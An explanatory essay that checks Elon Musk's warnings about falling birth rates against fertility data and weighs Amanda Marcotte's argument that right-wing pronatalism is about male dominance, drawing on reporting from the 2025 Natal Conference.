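# Amanda Marcotte on Elon Musk's pronatalism, and whether it is a longtermist idea

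## Elon Musk's warnings about falling birth rates

Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children and that society or government should encourage it. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, is its most prominent advocate. He has 14 known children and has warned since at least 2021 that low birth rates threaten civilization.

Amanda Marcotte, a senior politics writer at Salon, is one of the American journalists who oppose Musk on this. She wrote *Troll Nation*, a book about how the American right came to worship Donald Trump, and has a newsletter and a weekly YouTube show, both called *Standing Room Only*. She objects to Musk's drive to father many children and to the right-wing movement for higher birth rates around him, which she thinks is more about male dominance than care for families.

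Other critics connect Musk with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres count longtermism among seven linked ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, not Marcotte, brought the longtermist reading of Musk to Salon. Judging either criticism requires knowing what Musk has claimed and how much of it the figures support.

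### What Musk has said

Musk calls the danger of falling birth rates "population collapse". In 2021 he called it potentially the greatest risk to the future of civilization, as Ma (2024) recounts in *Elon Musk and others urging people to have more kids...* In 2022 he dropped the "potentially" and posted that "a collapsing birth rate is the biggest danger civilisation faces by far", as quoted in Prospect's *Elon Musk's IVF obsession* (2025). He also ranked population collapse above global warming in a post that David Karpf, a scholar of political communication at George Washington University, rebutted at length a few months later.

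In 2023 Musk urged people in Italy and other developed countries to have more children, this time on business grounds, saying that companies thinking of investing in Italy ask whether there will be enough people working. *Make America Fertile Again* (Brown, 2025) quotes another, undated remark by Musk that "it should be considered a national emergency to have kids."

Musk gave his starkest warning on Fox News in March 2025, when he was a regular presence in the Trump White House. He said that the birth rate was very low in almost every country and that "unless that changes, civilization will disappear." He added that nothing seemed to be turning the trend around and that "humanity is dying." NPR (2025) broadcast these clips alongside two others from the same months. In one, Musk puts the chance of annihilation by artificial intelligence at "only" 20 percent. In the other, he suggests that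 an election for a single seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court will affect the entire destiny of humanity. His claim about the court race is a reason to discount his warnings somewhat. But he has put birth rates at or near the top of his list of dangers for years, and his claim that they threaten civilization is worth checking against the numbers.

### How to read a fertility rate

Demographers usually measure birth rates with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. Statisticians calculate it from one year's data on women of all ages, so it doesn't describe any actual woman's life.

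*Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), a report from the National Center for Health Statistics, gives the latest American figures for births per 1,000 women in each five-year age group. For the calculation, one adds up these rates, multiplies by five because a woman spends five years in each group, and divides by 1,000.

| Age of mother | Births per 1,000 women, 2024 | Births per 1,000 women, 2025 |
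|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 15–19 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| 20–24 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| 25–29 | 89.5 | 85.6 |
| 30–34 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| 35–39 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| 40–44 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 45 and over | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sum | 319.9 | 314.8 |
| Total fertility rate | 1.60 | 1.57 |

The Wall Street Journal did the same sum for 2025, in an article that To Vima carried, and also got 1.57, a record low.

Fertility rates are compared with the replacement level, the rate that keeps a population steady without migration. In rich countries it is about 2.1 children per woman. It exceeds two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. The replacement level is higher where more children die young, so the global figure is slightly above 2.1.

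Ignoring migration, a country with a fertility rate of 1.6 has generations roughly three quarters the size of the one before, since 1.6 divided by the replacement rate of 2.1 is 0.76. A thousand women have about 760 daughters who reach adulthood, 580 granddaughters and 440 great-granddaughters. If a generation lasts thirty years, the number of births halves in about 75 years. The fertility rate in the United States is now slightly below 1.6.

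Part of the fall in the American birth rate may be due to women having children later rather than having fewer, and one year's data can't distinguish the two. Between 2024 and 2025 the rate for women aged 20 to 24 fell by 6 percent, while the rate for women in their early thirties rose. If today's 22-year-olds have the children they are putting off when they are 34, they will average more than 1.57 children each. But they may not have them later. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) opens with a mother who had her daughter at 37 and has decided, partly because of the cost, to have only one child.

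Some of the long-term decline in births comes from changes that few people would want to undo. The sociologist Karen Benjamin Guzzo told NPR in 2025 that American women had about two children each until the Great Recession. The number has fallen since then partly because the country reduced teenage and unintended births. Hamilton and colleagues found that the birth rate has fallen 72 percent among teenagers since 2007, compared with 23 percent among all women aged 15 to 44. American women had 3,606,400 babies in 2025, 1 percent fewer than the year before.

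### Ageing, shrinking and ending

Musk's warnings conflate three claims: that populations will age, that they will shrink, and that civilization will end. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The world's population is almost certain to age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that by the late 2070s, 2.2 billion people will be 65 or over, more than the number of children under 18. Everyone who will be 65 by then is already alive, so the main uncertainty is the number of children. In the United States, the median age reached 39.4 in 2025.

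The cost of an ageing population depends on policy as much as demography. Public pensions such as Social Security depend on several workers paying in for each retiree, and a lower birth rate means fewer workers. Two of Musk's critics, Emily Klancher Merchant, who teaches science and technology studies, and the demographer Win Brown, do not deny this, but they argue that America can keep Social Security solvent by admitting more immigrants and taxing income above the present cap. They consider calls for more babies instead a Ponzi scheme, because it relies on new entrants to pay off earlier investors and puts most of the burden on women. Musk's answer, which Ma quotes, was that there is "something deeply misanthropic about these people," which does not address their argument. A stronger reply would have been that immigration can fill the gap in one country only by taking workers from another,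 and that fewer and fewer countries have young populations. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) suggests a remedy that does not depend on migration, which is to invest in health and education so that people can work productively well past the traditional retirement age.

Musk is right that the world's population is heading towards decline, and forecasts have moved closer to his view. In its 2024 projections, which are still current, the United Nations expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which together have 28 percent of the world's people.

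Newer estimates are lower. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. Their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a model of 236 countries since 1950 that separates a component shared by all countries from each country's own trend. Of the country trends, 219 point downward and none is levelling off. The steepest recent falls have come in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, the groups whose larger families used to offset small ones elsewhere. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that world population would peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date. In *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平*,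 the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) puts that peak at 9 billion and the present world fertility rate at about 2.2 or less.

Forecasters therefore disagree about when world population will peak and at what level. The IMF's magazine put world fertility at 2.24 births per woman in 2025 and projected that it would fall below 2.1 only around 2050. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think it has probably already crossed that threshold, about 25 years earlier. The UN's projections also span a wide range. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz 2026) reports that if birth rates fall faster than in the UN's main scenario, world population will start to fall in the early 2060s.

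Nobody in this debate expects the world's population to fall soon, because past growth has left many young people who have yet to have children. The UN attributes 79 percent of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum. "Collapse" is a poor word for a population that will keep growing for thirty to sixty years. Musk also overstates a strong case when he says that the birth rate is very low in almost every country. More than half of countries are below 2.1 births per woman, and more than two-thirds of people live in them, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*.

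Musk offers the least support for his warning about the end of civilization. In *Pronatalism*, his 2023 essay responding to the global-warming post, Karpf asks what calamity Musk and his allies are trying to avert. He looks for an answer on the website of Malcolm and Simone Collins, a married couple who are among the best-known pronatalist campaigners, and finds two main arguments.

One argument is that markets are built on the assumption that each generation will be larger than the last, so a shrinking population will drag down stock prices and disrupt basic financial instruments. Karpf grants that this may happen, but replies that "the stock market is not civilization."

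The other argument is about South Korea, where current birth rates would leave six great-grandchildren for every hundred people alive today. The Collinses liken this to a disease that kills 94 percent of the population. Their arithmetic is correct. At about 0.8 children per woman, a hundred people would have about forty children, sixteen grandchildren and six great-grandchildren. Karpf objects to the comparison because a disease kills people, whereas low birth rates come from couples individually deciding to have small families. He also distrusts the idea of an endangered ethnic group, because the count leaves out everyone who emigrates or marries an outsider. Because the Collinses dismiss both immigration and automation as remedies, he suspects that they really want more babies from the right kind of people.

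In Karpf's own, undramatic forecast, democratic governments will raise taxes or borrow to care for the old, output will dip for a time, and the country will come to resemble "significant chunks of Florida." Under authoritarian rule, he expects many old people to die in squalor. He calls that cruel, but points out that the social safety net is less than a century old and that civilization existed before it.

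One of Karpf's premises was that birth rates were stabilizing at around replacement and that world population would settle between 8.8 and 10.4 billion. The 2026 estimates contradict the first part, and if fertility stays below replacement, the population will not settle at all. This doesn't undermine his main point, which is about what life would be like in an older and smaller society, and the newer figures don't show that such a society would fall apart.

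Musk is right mathematically that fertility held below replacement forever would reduce the population to zero, and his Fox News claim was conditional, since he said civilization will disappear *unless that changes*. But it matters a great deal how long this would take. If world fertility fell to 1.6 and stayed there after the population peaked at 9 billion, about 600 million people would be left after three hundred years, not far from the number alive in 1600. Extinction would require the same rate to hold for many more centuries, through every change in medicine, work, religion and family life. World fertility was 5 as recently as 1950, and nobody can say what it will be in 2300. A forecast of extinction assumes that low fertility will last until then and beyond, which is an extrapolation, however firm the present trend.

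Karpf does not really answer a more modest case for alarm. The economist Dean Spears, whom Prospect quotes, argues that progress over the past two centuries came as the number of people who could make discoveries grew, and that lives may improve more slowly if the population shrinks. If Spears is right, depopulation would be a serious loss, though not the disappearance that Musk describes.

The difference affects what people will accept as a remedy. If low birth rates were an existential threat, Karpf writes, parental leave and free preschool would soon look inadequate and the next proposals would be coercive. Catherine Pakaluk, an economist and mother of eight who has spoken at a pronatalist conference, has a similar worry. She told Brown that once people treat low birth rates as an apocalypse, they stop weighing drawbacks against benefits. Wherever she lectures on the subject, she said,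 someone asks whether women should be stopped from going to college.

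## Marcotte's argument: male dominance, not care for families

Pakaluk worries about where alarm over birth rates could lead. Marcotte is more suspicious, and thinks much of the American right uses the alarm as a cover for older grievances, above all about women's independence. She has argued this in several Salon columns since 2024, mostly by looking at how prominent men on the right, chiefly Musk, behave as fathers and what their admirers will excuse.

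### What the Wall Street Journal reported

Marcotte's first column on Musk's children responds to a Wall Street Journal investigation, *The Tactics Elon Musk Uses to Manage His ‘Legion’ of Babies* (Mattioli, 2025), which reported that Musk had at least 14 children with four women and that people close to him believe the true number is much higher. While the conservative influencer Ashley St. Clair was pregnant with his son, Musk texted her that they would need surrogates "to reach legion-level before the apocalypse." He also messaged Tiffany Fong, a cryptocurrency influencer he had never met, to ask whether she would have his child. She didn't go ahead. His attention had raised her earnings on X, but when he learned that she had told others about his request, he unfollowed her and her earnings fell.

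Much of the report is about money and secrecy. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, asked St. Clair to leave Musk's name off their son's birth certificate. He then offered her $15 million, plus $100,000 a month until the boy turned 21, if she kept the father's identity secret. She refused to sign, partly because she thought the terms would make her son feel illegitimate. In February 2025 she announced the birth on X. Four days later Musk withdrew the $15 million, and he cut the monthly support to $40,000 and then to $20,000 during the court fight that followed. A person familiar with Musk's thinking told the Journal that he prefers to settle such matters privately for the child's safety.

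### What the right excused

In *Elon Musk’s baby mama drama matters*, which Salon published on 21 April 2025, Marcotte moves from this report to a conclusion about Musk's admirers. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Musk pays women to have his babies and does little of what a father normally does.
2. The Christian right treats him as a hero and is "largely staying mum" about his conduct.
3. People who cared about family values would object.
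4. So the Christian right never cared about family values. It cares about male dominance, and a rich man who pays women to bear his children looks like an "alpha male."

She adds that the same people revere Trump despite his three marriages and his adultery.

The first premise is mostly sound, though Marcotte exaggerates it. She writes of "scores of women", but Mattioli found four mothers. She says Musk bribed women to have babies, but the payments Mattioli describes are mainly for supporting children and keeping quiet about them, and St. Clair conceived during a romance. Still, Musk did offer a mother money to keep quiet about their son, and withdrew it after she spoke publicly.

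The second premise needs more qualification, because several conservatives had objected before Marcotte wrote. The Washington Times (2025) reported that St. Clair's announcement had split conservatives online. Tim Carney of the American Enterprise Institute called Musk's behavior "perverse" and warned conservatives not to let him lead them into hedging on marriage. Matt Gaetz, a former Republican congressman, joined the celebrations. Jeremy Boreing, a founder of the Daily Wire, thought people should respond to any birth with congratulations, but also that children deserve married parents.

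Days before Marcotte's column, Patrick T. Brown of the Ethics and Public Policy Center complained in The Dispatch's *A Pro-Natalism for Normies* (2025) that Republicans were "excusing Musk's modern-day harem." The sociologist Brad Wilcox posted "This is not the way." Deseret News' *Can womanizing save the world?* (2025) quoted him in its own religious case against Musk. Wilcox followed the post with an Atlantic essay, *Musk’s High-Tech Polygamy Is a Dead End* (2025).

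"Largely" leaves room for exceptions, and Brown would have had no complaint if Republicans had been condemning Musk. The Week's *Elon Musk has his 'legion.'* described pronatalist Republicans as increasingly seeing him as a champion. Musk's conservative critics were commentators and scholars, not elected officials. But they are the conservatives who write most about marriage and family, and Marcotte's claim that "these folks never cared" is wrong about them.

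Even where the silence was real, male dominance is not the only explanation. Musk had put more than $250 million into electing Trump, and people often keep quiet about a useful ally's bad behavior. The comparison with Trump doesn't rule this out, since he is an ally too. A better test would be a case where loyalty to one's own side and contempt for women would lead to different reactions.

In August 2026, during the trial of Lindsay Clancy, a mother who had killed her children, Carney (2026), in *The anti-family Right*, described conservative commentators turning on new mothers with postpartum depression. Matt Walsh attributed much of the "depression" to the demands of a baby and said that selfish parents find the adjustment harder. When Emily Zanotti, a Catholic conservative, likened pregnancy to Christ's sacrifice, the Trump supporter Jack Posobiec mocked her as a feminist. Zanotti was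 on his side of politics, so partisanship doesn't explain the scorn. Carney concluded that a conservatism that denigrates motherly sacrifice is the one in "left-wing feminists' caricature." He was writing about men on X and still thinks the left is often hostile to marriage, but his description is close to Marcotte's account even though he is her opponent. Three days later, Marcotte wrote about the same trial in Salon, arguing that the right can't admit how hard motherhood is because it has been telling women that having children is easy.

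### Contests over manhood

Marcotte also argues in the April 2025 column that this culture leaves men isolated. She says right-wing influencers compete for attention by trying to outdo each other in proving their manhood, which leads to steroid abuse, all-meat diets and ever harsher advice about women. Men who take the advice drive women away and end up alone, which suits the influencers, because angry and isolated men are their audience. She thinks Musk himself is lonely and, despite having over a dozen children, "doesn't seem to have a family."

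She offers little evidence for her causal claim. The journalist Vera Papisova spent a year meeting men on a right-wing dating app and found them deeply insecure, but men who were already insecure may be the ones who seek out such influencers. Marcotte also doubts that anyone wants to live in the compound Musk planned in Austin for his children and their mothers, but Mattioli reported that Shivon Zilis, an executive at his company Neuralink, lives there with the four children she has with Musk, who comes and goes.

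If Marcotte is right about the influencers, though, they are working against higher birth rates. Carney joked that the men of the online right must have bet on marriage and birth rates falling further. American married women had 84.2 births per 1,000 in 2022 and unmarried women 37.2, according to The Patriot Post's *Musk Half Right About Fertility Crisis* (2025). Couples who want children are more likely to marry, so the gap overstates the effect of marriage itself. But Patrick Brown also attributes part of the fall in births to the decline of marriage, and men who make themselves unmarriageable add to that decline.

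### Counting children

Marcotte returned to Musk in *MAGA loves bad dads*, a Salon column of 16 February 2026 about Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. She argues that right-wing media judge a father by how many children he has produced, and that this turns children into a commodity, which encourages neglect or abuse. In her view, fathers can take the credit for a large family because the movement regards raising children as women's work. In her newsletter, under the title *The right breeds bad dads*, she ties the preference for quantity over quality to "ugly views on power and gender," which connects this argument to the earlier one about dominance.

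Marcotte has good evidence that people on the right keep count of children. Fox News ran a segment ranking Trump's cabinet members by how many they have. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, boasts of his seven children, and Vice President JD Vance boasts of a fourth on the way. Charlie Kirk, the founder of Turning Point USA, who died in September 2025, told people to marry young and "have more kids than they can afford" while favoring cuts to the public spending that poorer families rely on.

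The evidence of neglect is uneven, and it is strongest for Musk. He has rejected his transgender daughter, Vivian Wilson. By January 2026 he and St. Clair were in a custody battle, and she stated in court filings that he had seen their son only a handful of times, as Molloy (2026) reported in *A Conservative Influencer Apologized for Her Anti-Trans Past*. Marcotte also cites accusations by Grimes, the musician with whom Musk has three children, but leaves out that the two settled their custody case and now have the children on alternate weeks.

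Marcotte's other examples are weaker. Hegseth called his wife "the rock and the stability" of their home, and Vance admitted to handling a tantrum badly. Many devoted parents could say the same of themselves. She includes Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary and a father of nine, because he defended weaker fuel-efficiency standards by saying they would bring back the station wagon. She objects that the extra pollution will give children asthma and worsen the climate they grow up in. She may well be right, but that is a criticism of his policy, not of how he treats his own children.

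Marcotte hand-picked these men and doesn't compare them with fathers of small families or with liberal fathers, so she can't show that prizing large families makes men neglectful. Conservatives have complained about this kind of selection before. *Please don't write off baby-making as 'right wing'* (Washington Examiner, 2024) calls it "nut-picking," meaning that a journalist finds the silliest person at a rally and presents him as typical. The charge only partly fits Marcotte, because a vice president and two cabinet secretaries are not fringe figures. What they boast about is some evidence of what their party admires, but much weaker evidence of how millions of conservative fathers behave at home.

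People who otherwise share little with Marcotte also worry that children are being treated as commodities. Prospect quotes Vivian Wilson's description of her assigned sex as "a commodity that was bought and paid for," which implies that her parents used IVF to select boys. If so, her objection is to choosing a child's traits, which is different from valuing children for their number. Patrick Brown fears that pronatalism like Musk's comes close to treating babies as entries on a spreadsheet. But he and the other conservatives want fathers to marry, while Marcotte wants them to be attentive and kind, and she would not accept marriage as proof that they are.

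She mentions race only briefly, writing that Kirk thought having many children virtuous "at least for white people" and was less happy when Black people did it. She had made race central a month earlier in *Don’t buy MAGA’s baby boom hype* (2026), where she called the campaign for more babies a project "aimed both at white-ifying America and destroying decades of women's progress." She cites a Federalist writer who tied falling native birth rates to the evils of immigration, and Trump supporters who were angry that Usha Vance, the vice president's wife, was having another child who would not be white. Mattioli reports that Musk, according to a person familiar with the conversation, was concerned that "Third World" countries have higher birth rates than the United States and Europe. These examples show that some pronatalists care whose babies are born, but they can't show how many do.

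### Whether the alarm is a pretext

Marcotte also disputes the demographic claim itself in the January 2026 column. She calls panic over birth rates a "pretext" for resentment of social change, racial diversity and women's equality. She finds the idea that the world is running out of children "preposterous," since the population has grown from fewer than two billion to over eight billion in a century.

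That comparison counts the people alive now and leaves out births, which by the newest estimates are probably already too few to replace them. Marcotte also writes of "slightly lower birth rates," although the American rate has dropped by nearly a quarter since 2007. Her argument is stronger when she says that pronatalists who fear labor shortages ignore immigration, which could fill them in the United States, though not in every country at once.

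The word "pretext" fits Musk rather badly. He tells friends that educated people must have more children, and acting on that belief has hurt his reputation somewhat. Elizabeth Bruenig, an Atlantic writer who has written scathingly about him, suggested in an interview covered by Mediaite's *HOW Many Kids Does Elon Musk Have?* that he may feel a duty to give the world very intelligent offspring. One can find that belief ugly and still think it sincere. Even if every pronatalist were insincere, the forecasts would still need checking on their merits, because Musk's treatment of St. Clair doesn't affect South Korea's fertility rate. The Patriot Post's columnist agreed with Musk that the world needs more babies but called his approach "wrong, immoral and ultimately counterproductive."

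Some people on the left also worry about falling birth rates. Bruenig has argued that "pronatalism is not inherently right-wing," in an essay that the feminist blog We Hunted the Mammoth quotes at length in *Liz Bruenig and the white-baby men*. She would make giving birth free, offer free child care and pay families a monthly allowance. The columnist Michelle Goldberg, as summarized in The Week's *Baby bonus*, takes declining fertility seriously as a global problem. *After the Spike*, a book by Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, makes a case for concern without the gender politics that Marcotte attacks. Marcotte knows that the worry reaches beyond the right, since she complains of centrists at the Atlantic and the New York Times who "buy into the conservative freakout," but calling them gullible doesn't answer their arguments.

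We Hunted the Mammoth replies to Bruenig more fully, arguing that leftists already support these policies because they make life better for parents and children, and that the policies do little to raise birth rates anyway. Hungary spent heavily on loans, subsidies and tax breaks for parents, and its birth rate rose for a time and then fell back. The journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus made a similar point to Michigan Public (2025) about Scandinavia, where birth rates dropped sharply despite generous leave and child care. Marcotte endorses the liberal explanation that Americans have few children because jobs are insecure and health care is expensive, but the Scandinavian decline suggests that this is at most a partial explanation.

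### A stronger version of her case

Marcotte could answer many of these objections by relying less on the right's silence about Musk and more on which parents the right honors and what it is willing to pay for. The argument that follows is a reconstruction, though many of its parts are hers.

Marcotte (2024) pointed out that when Vance derided "childless cat ladies," his targets included Kamala Harris, a stepmother. This is better evidence for her thesis than anything about Musk, because someone who mainly wanted children to be loved and looked after would honor anyone who raised them. Marcotte also named Pete Buttigieg as an adoptive father, but he and his husband were still trying to adopt when Vance made the remark in 2021. She was even less careful about Vance's idea of giving parents an extra vote for each child. She called it a backdoor attempt to end women's suffrage, arguing that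 fathers would cast most of the extra votes, but gave no evidence that they would.

Someone who mainly wanted more births would also be pleased when a 36-year-old woman took steps to have a child later. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in August 2026 that she had frozen her eggs, influencers who had been calling for more babies attacked her, and Marcotte wrote a Salon column about their hypocrisy. Others on the right were less hostile. The Washington Examiner's *AOC just accidentally proved conservative family values right* (2026) told conservatives not to join the mockery, and Katie Miller, a podcaster married to a senior Trump aide, gave the decision qualified approval, according to First Things' *AOC’s Illogical Case for Egg Freezing*. Ocasio-Cortez is also a leading Democrat, so the attacks may have had as much to do with her party as with her sex.

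The policy evidence is harder to dismiss. Kim (2026), in *Women Aren't “Under-babied.” They're Under Threat*, reports that the Heritage Foundation, one of the most influential conservative think tanks, blames feminism for falling fertility. KFF Health News' *Trump Wants Americans To Make More Babies* contrasts the administration's baby bonuses with its cuts to support that families already had. Those cuts extended to the federal office that oversees child support enforcement, according to a ProPublica article quoted by We Hunted the Mammoth. A government that wanted fathers to take responsibility would have protected that office first. In The New Republic's *The Trump Administration Isn’t Pro-Family. It’s Pro-Patriarchy*, a researcher named Calarco argues that such cuts leave women with fewer options and more dependent on men.

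A defender of the administration could answer that it cut programs of every kind, so these cuts reflect a dislike of federal spending and not a view about women. It has also considered paying $5,000 for each birth and helping with the cost of IVF, neither of which requires a woman to give up her job. The reconstructed argument therefore works best against people who blame women's education or careers for low birth rates and propose to do something about it, and doesn't apply to everyone who wants more children born. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (Reason, 2025) accepts that for some people pronatalism comes from anxiety about the role of women, but she argues that it doesn't require that anxiety, or even expensive government schemes to raise the birth rate.

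## What the 2025 Natal Conference shows about the movement

One place to look for that anxiety is the Natal Conference (NatalCon), the movement's best-known meeting, where pronatalists have gathered twice in Austin, Texas. If pronatalism is chiefly about male dominance, that should be visible there. Marcotte doesn't discuss the conference in her columns on Musk and birth rates. AlterNet's *What MAGA gets painfully wrong about dads* mentions it in a summary of her February 2026 column, but the wording is AlterNet's.

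### The organizer, the speakers and the singles

Kevin Dolan, a Mormon father of six, started the conference after watching a Tucker Carlson documentary about falling testosterone levels. He worked as a data scientist until 2021, when an antifascist group exposed him as the author of anonymous racist and antisemitic posts and his employer fired him. He then founded Exit, a men's society, some of whose members have lost jobs in similar ways.

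The first NatalCon, in December 2023, drew about a hundred people, according to REDEF's *The Far Right’s Campaign to Explode the Population*. Dolan told them that long-term population decline makes economic growth impossible to maintain, and so "we are sitting on the bubble of all bubbles." Before the conference, Bingamon and Thompson (2023) pointed out in *The Eugenic Circus Comes to Town* that none of the sixteen advertised speakers was an academic specializing in birth rates.

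The second conference, in March 2025, was twice the size of the first. *How Did Having Babies Become Right-Wing?* (Kearns, 2025) reported that about 200 people came and that it sold out at $1,000 a ticket. There seems to have been no third conference, as LittleSis' *A pronatal eugenicists conference held in Austin, TX* lists only the 2023 and 2025 meetings.

Dolan had recruited more professors for 2025, including Pakaluk and the economist Bryan Caplan. He also invited Jack Posobiec, the Trump supporter who later mocked Emily Zanotti as a feminist. Posobiec told the opening dinner that "this is a war, and natalism is our sword and shield." Jonathan Keeperman spoke at the conference and sponsored it. His company, Passage Publishing, sells books arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

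Most of the speeches were much milder than the speakers' reputations. Kiera Butler of Mother Jones, whom Dolan had turned away, obtained recordings and found every speech bland except Posobiec's. Keeperman complained that parents spend their lives driving children to activities. Peachy Keenan, the pseudonymous author of *Domestic Extremist*, said that the movement had to be about maternal love. Butler suspected that the speakers were softening their views for ordinary attendees, and Keenan's record supports that suspicion. In 2023 Keenan had told the same conference that she didn't want to market natalism to progressive feminists.

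The organizers also tried matchmaking. Single people wore yellow wristbands, and in one session Keenan and Simone Collins interviewed two "very eligible bachelorettes" before a mostly male audience. *The women who think the world needs more babies*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, reports that the discussion soon turned from the women's difficulties to the men's. Keenan advised the men to lower the age range on their dating apps. Sabba Manyara, one of the two women, suggested they try valuing the ambitions of the women they dated. In another session, led by the founder of a dating app, a man proposed that men should have to donate to a charity of a woman's choice before messaging her. Jacobin's *“NatalCon” and the Contradictions of the Pronatalist Right* reports that the matchmaking failed because so few women had come.

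### Tech and trad

Pronatalists usually divide their movement into two camps, the "techs" and the "trads." The techs want to raise birth rates through technology, and many of them also want to choose which children are born. The Collinses, the couple whose arguments about South Korea Karpf disputed, belong to this camp. They use IVF and say they have their embryos screened for illness, mental health and likely intelligence. Simone Collins told Baxter (2026), in *Pronatalism is Desperate to Recruit Women Into Its Bizarre, Dark Reality*, that her latest choice was between an embryo with genetic markers for Alzheimer's disease and one with markers for cancer. She rejected the one with the Alzheimer's markers because research into the disease had just suffered a setback.

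The trads are mostly religious and want people to marry earlier and have large families within marriage. Many oppose IVF because it usually involves discarding embryos. Genetic selection is worse in their view because its purpose is to decide which embryos to discard. Emma Waters, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, objects that the technology "does not heal the unhealthy embryos — it destroys them," as quoted by Del Valle, in *Competing Moral Visions*. An attendee told Del Valle that Heritage, which had been at the first conference, stayed away from the second.

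The camps also divide over women's careers, though less neatly. Many techs want to make it possible for women to have children later, by freezing their eggs or eventually by growing eggs from stem cells. Elizabeth Nolan Brown contrasts them with those she calls anxious pronatalists, mostly men online, who revile older mothers almost as much as childless women. She thinks these men want women to start having children young partly so that women will compete less for jobs and depend more on husbands. That motive would explain the attacks on Ocasio-Cortez for freezing her eggs better than a wish for more babies would.

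Butler expected the camps to be at odds in Austin but found them mostly aligned, above all in their support for the Republican Party. Pakaluk, who spoke there, told Brown that the camps are "really at odds" and that it's "hardly fair" to call pronatalism a movement. Both can be right, because people can support the same party while disagreeing about what an embryo is. Given such disagreements, a criticism of one camp may not apply to the other.

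### What Dolan and Haywood want

The best evidence for Marcotte's thesis is what the men behind the conference have said elsewhere. On his podcast, Dolan described love between men and women as a "relationship between superior and inferior." He also said that anyone who wants to restore natural hierarchies should begin with the family. Lisa Hagen of NPR reported both remarks in Michigan Public's *They say they want Americans to have more babies*. Dolan made the second remark while reviewing a book by the hard-right writer Costin Alamariu, but he called the book fantastic and spoke of restoring hierarchy as "our goal."

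Dolan also links men's status to the birth rate. He told Butler that corporate work goes against men's instincts to "protect and preside and provide," and that this deadening culture is the real cause of falling fertility. He compared cash incentives to giving zoo pandas extra food to make them breed. Although he opened the first conference with economics, he thinks the cure is for men to recover a role they have lost. This is close to Marcotte's description, except that Dolan appears to believe in the demographic problem rather than just use it as a pretext.

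Charles Haywood, a businessman who made his money in shampoo, was blunter at the 2023 conference. He said that employers should go back to favoring men with families, that workplaces should be segregated by sex, and that "generally, women should not have careers" and society should stigmatize those who do. The audience applauded when he called for the repeal of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work. Haywood didn't speak in 2025, but he sponsored the event. Dolan may have kept him off the stage to broaden the conference's appeal, but he still accepted Haywood's support after hearing the 2023 speech.

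Scott Yenor, a political scientist at Boise State University, made a gentler version of the argument to Butler during the conference weekend. He belongs to a secretive fraternal order that Haywood unofficially leads. Yenor said most women want to stay home with their children, and that men as providers and women as homemakers should be the "life script" for about 70 percent of Americans. A couple can divide work this way without either dominating the other. But Yenor also complained that the Civil Rights Act had made it impossible to treat men and women differently. If most women already want to be homemakers, it's hard to see why employers need permission to discriminate against those who don't.

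Dolan's remarks on eugenics are weaker evidence on this point. In June 2023 he said that the pronatalist and eugenic positions were "very much aligned," and he has argued for selective breeding. This is strong evidence of whose children he wants born, which was Marcotte's other complaint, but not of his views on men and women. Simone Collins selects embryos for their genes, yet she told Hagen that Haywood's views were "so dumb."

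### Why so few women came

Hagen told Mosley (2025), the host of the radio program Fresh Air, that the audience was "95% men, absolutely." This was probably a slight exaggeration, since five percent of 200 people is ten, and the Times reporter alone describes at least eleven women at the conference, not counting Pakaluk. But nobody disputes that men vastly outnumbered women.

The organizers explained the shortage of women by saying that four female speakers had dropped out because they were pregnant or had a sick child to look after. Simone Collins put the number at six or more. But a few missing speakers can't explain the shortage in an audience of 200. Ben Ogilvie, a law student who had come hoping to meet someone, said that pronatalist women were busy having children. He may well be right, but the men had children too, and some of the male speakers had left theirs at home with the children's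 mothers. His explanation therefore depends on women doing most of the child care, which Marcotte says the movement takes for granted.

A conference about birth rates doesn't have to be as male as NatalCon was. Rebecca Luttinen, a doctoral student in demography, attended it and, two weeks later, the Population Association of America's meeting, where there seemed to be more women among the scholars and speakers. But many women become demographers, whereas NatalCon grew out of Dolan's circle of right-wing men. The imbalance shows whom the conference attracted, and perhaps whom it put off, but not what the men there wanted.

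Some of the women who did come found motherhood lonely and wanted to meet other women with large families. Others were happy but felt that their neighbors judged them. Hannah Centers, who home-schools three children in Tennessee, thought that women who want babies should "go girl boss that." A few spoke of obligation. Clara Chan, from Utah, said that women should take their jobs seriously, then corrected "jobs" to "duty."

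Emma Brizius fits Marcotte's account least well. She left a job in finance when she began having children and now has five. She had recently started a network for mothers like her who want to return to work in ways that suit a large family, and she came to Austin to recruit members. Her husband looked after most of the children that weekend. Posobiec's speech made her uneasy, and she told the Times she would hesitate to call herself a pronatalist. Butler also met people whose worries had nothing to do with men's authority, such as a single man caring alone for two parents with dementia and a woman who had been through many rounds of IVF.

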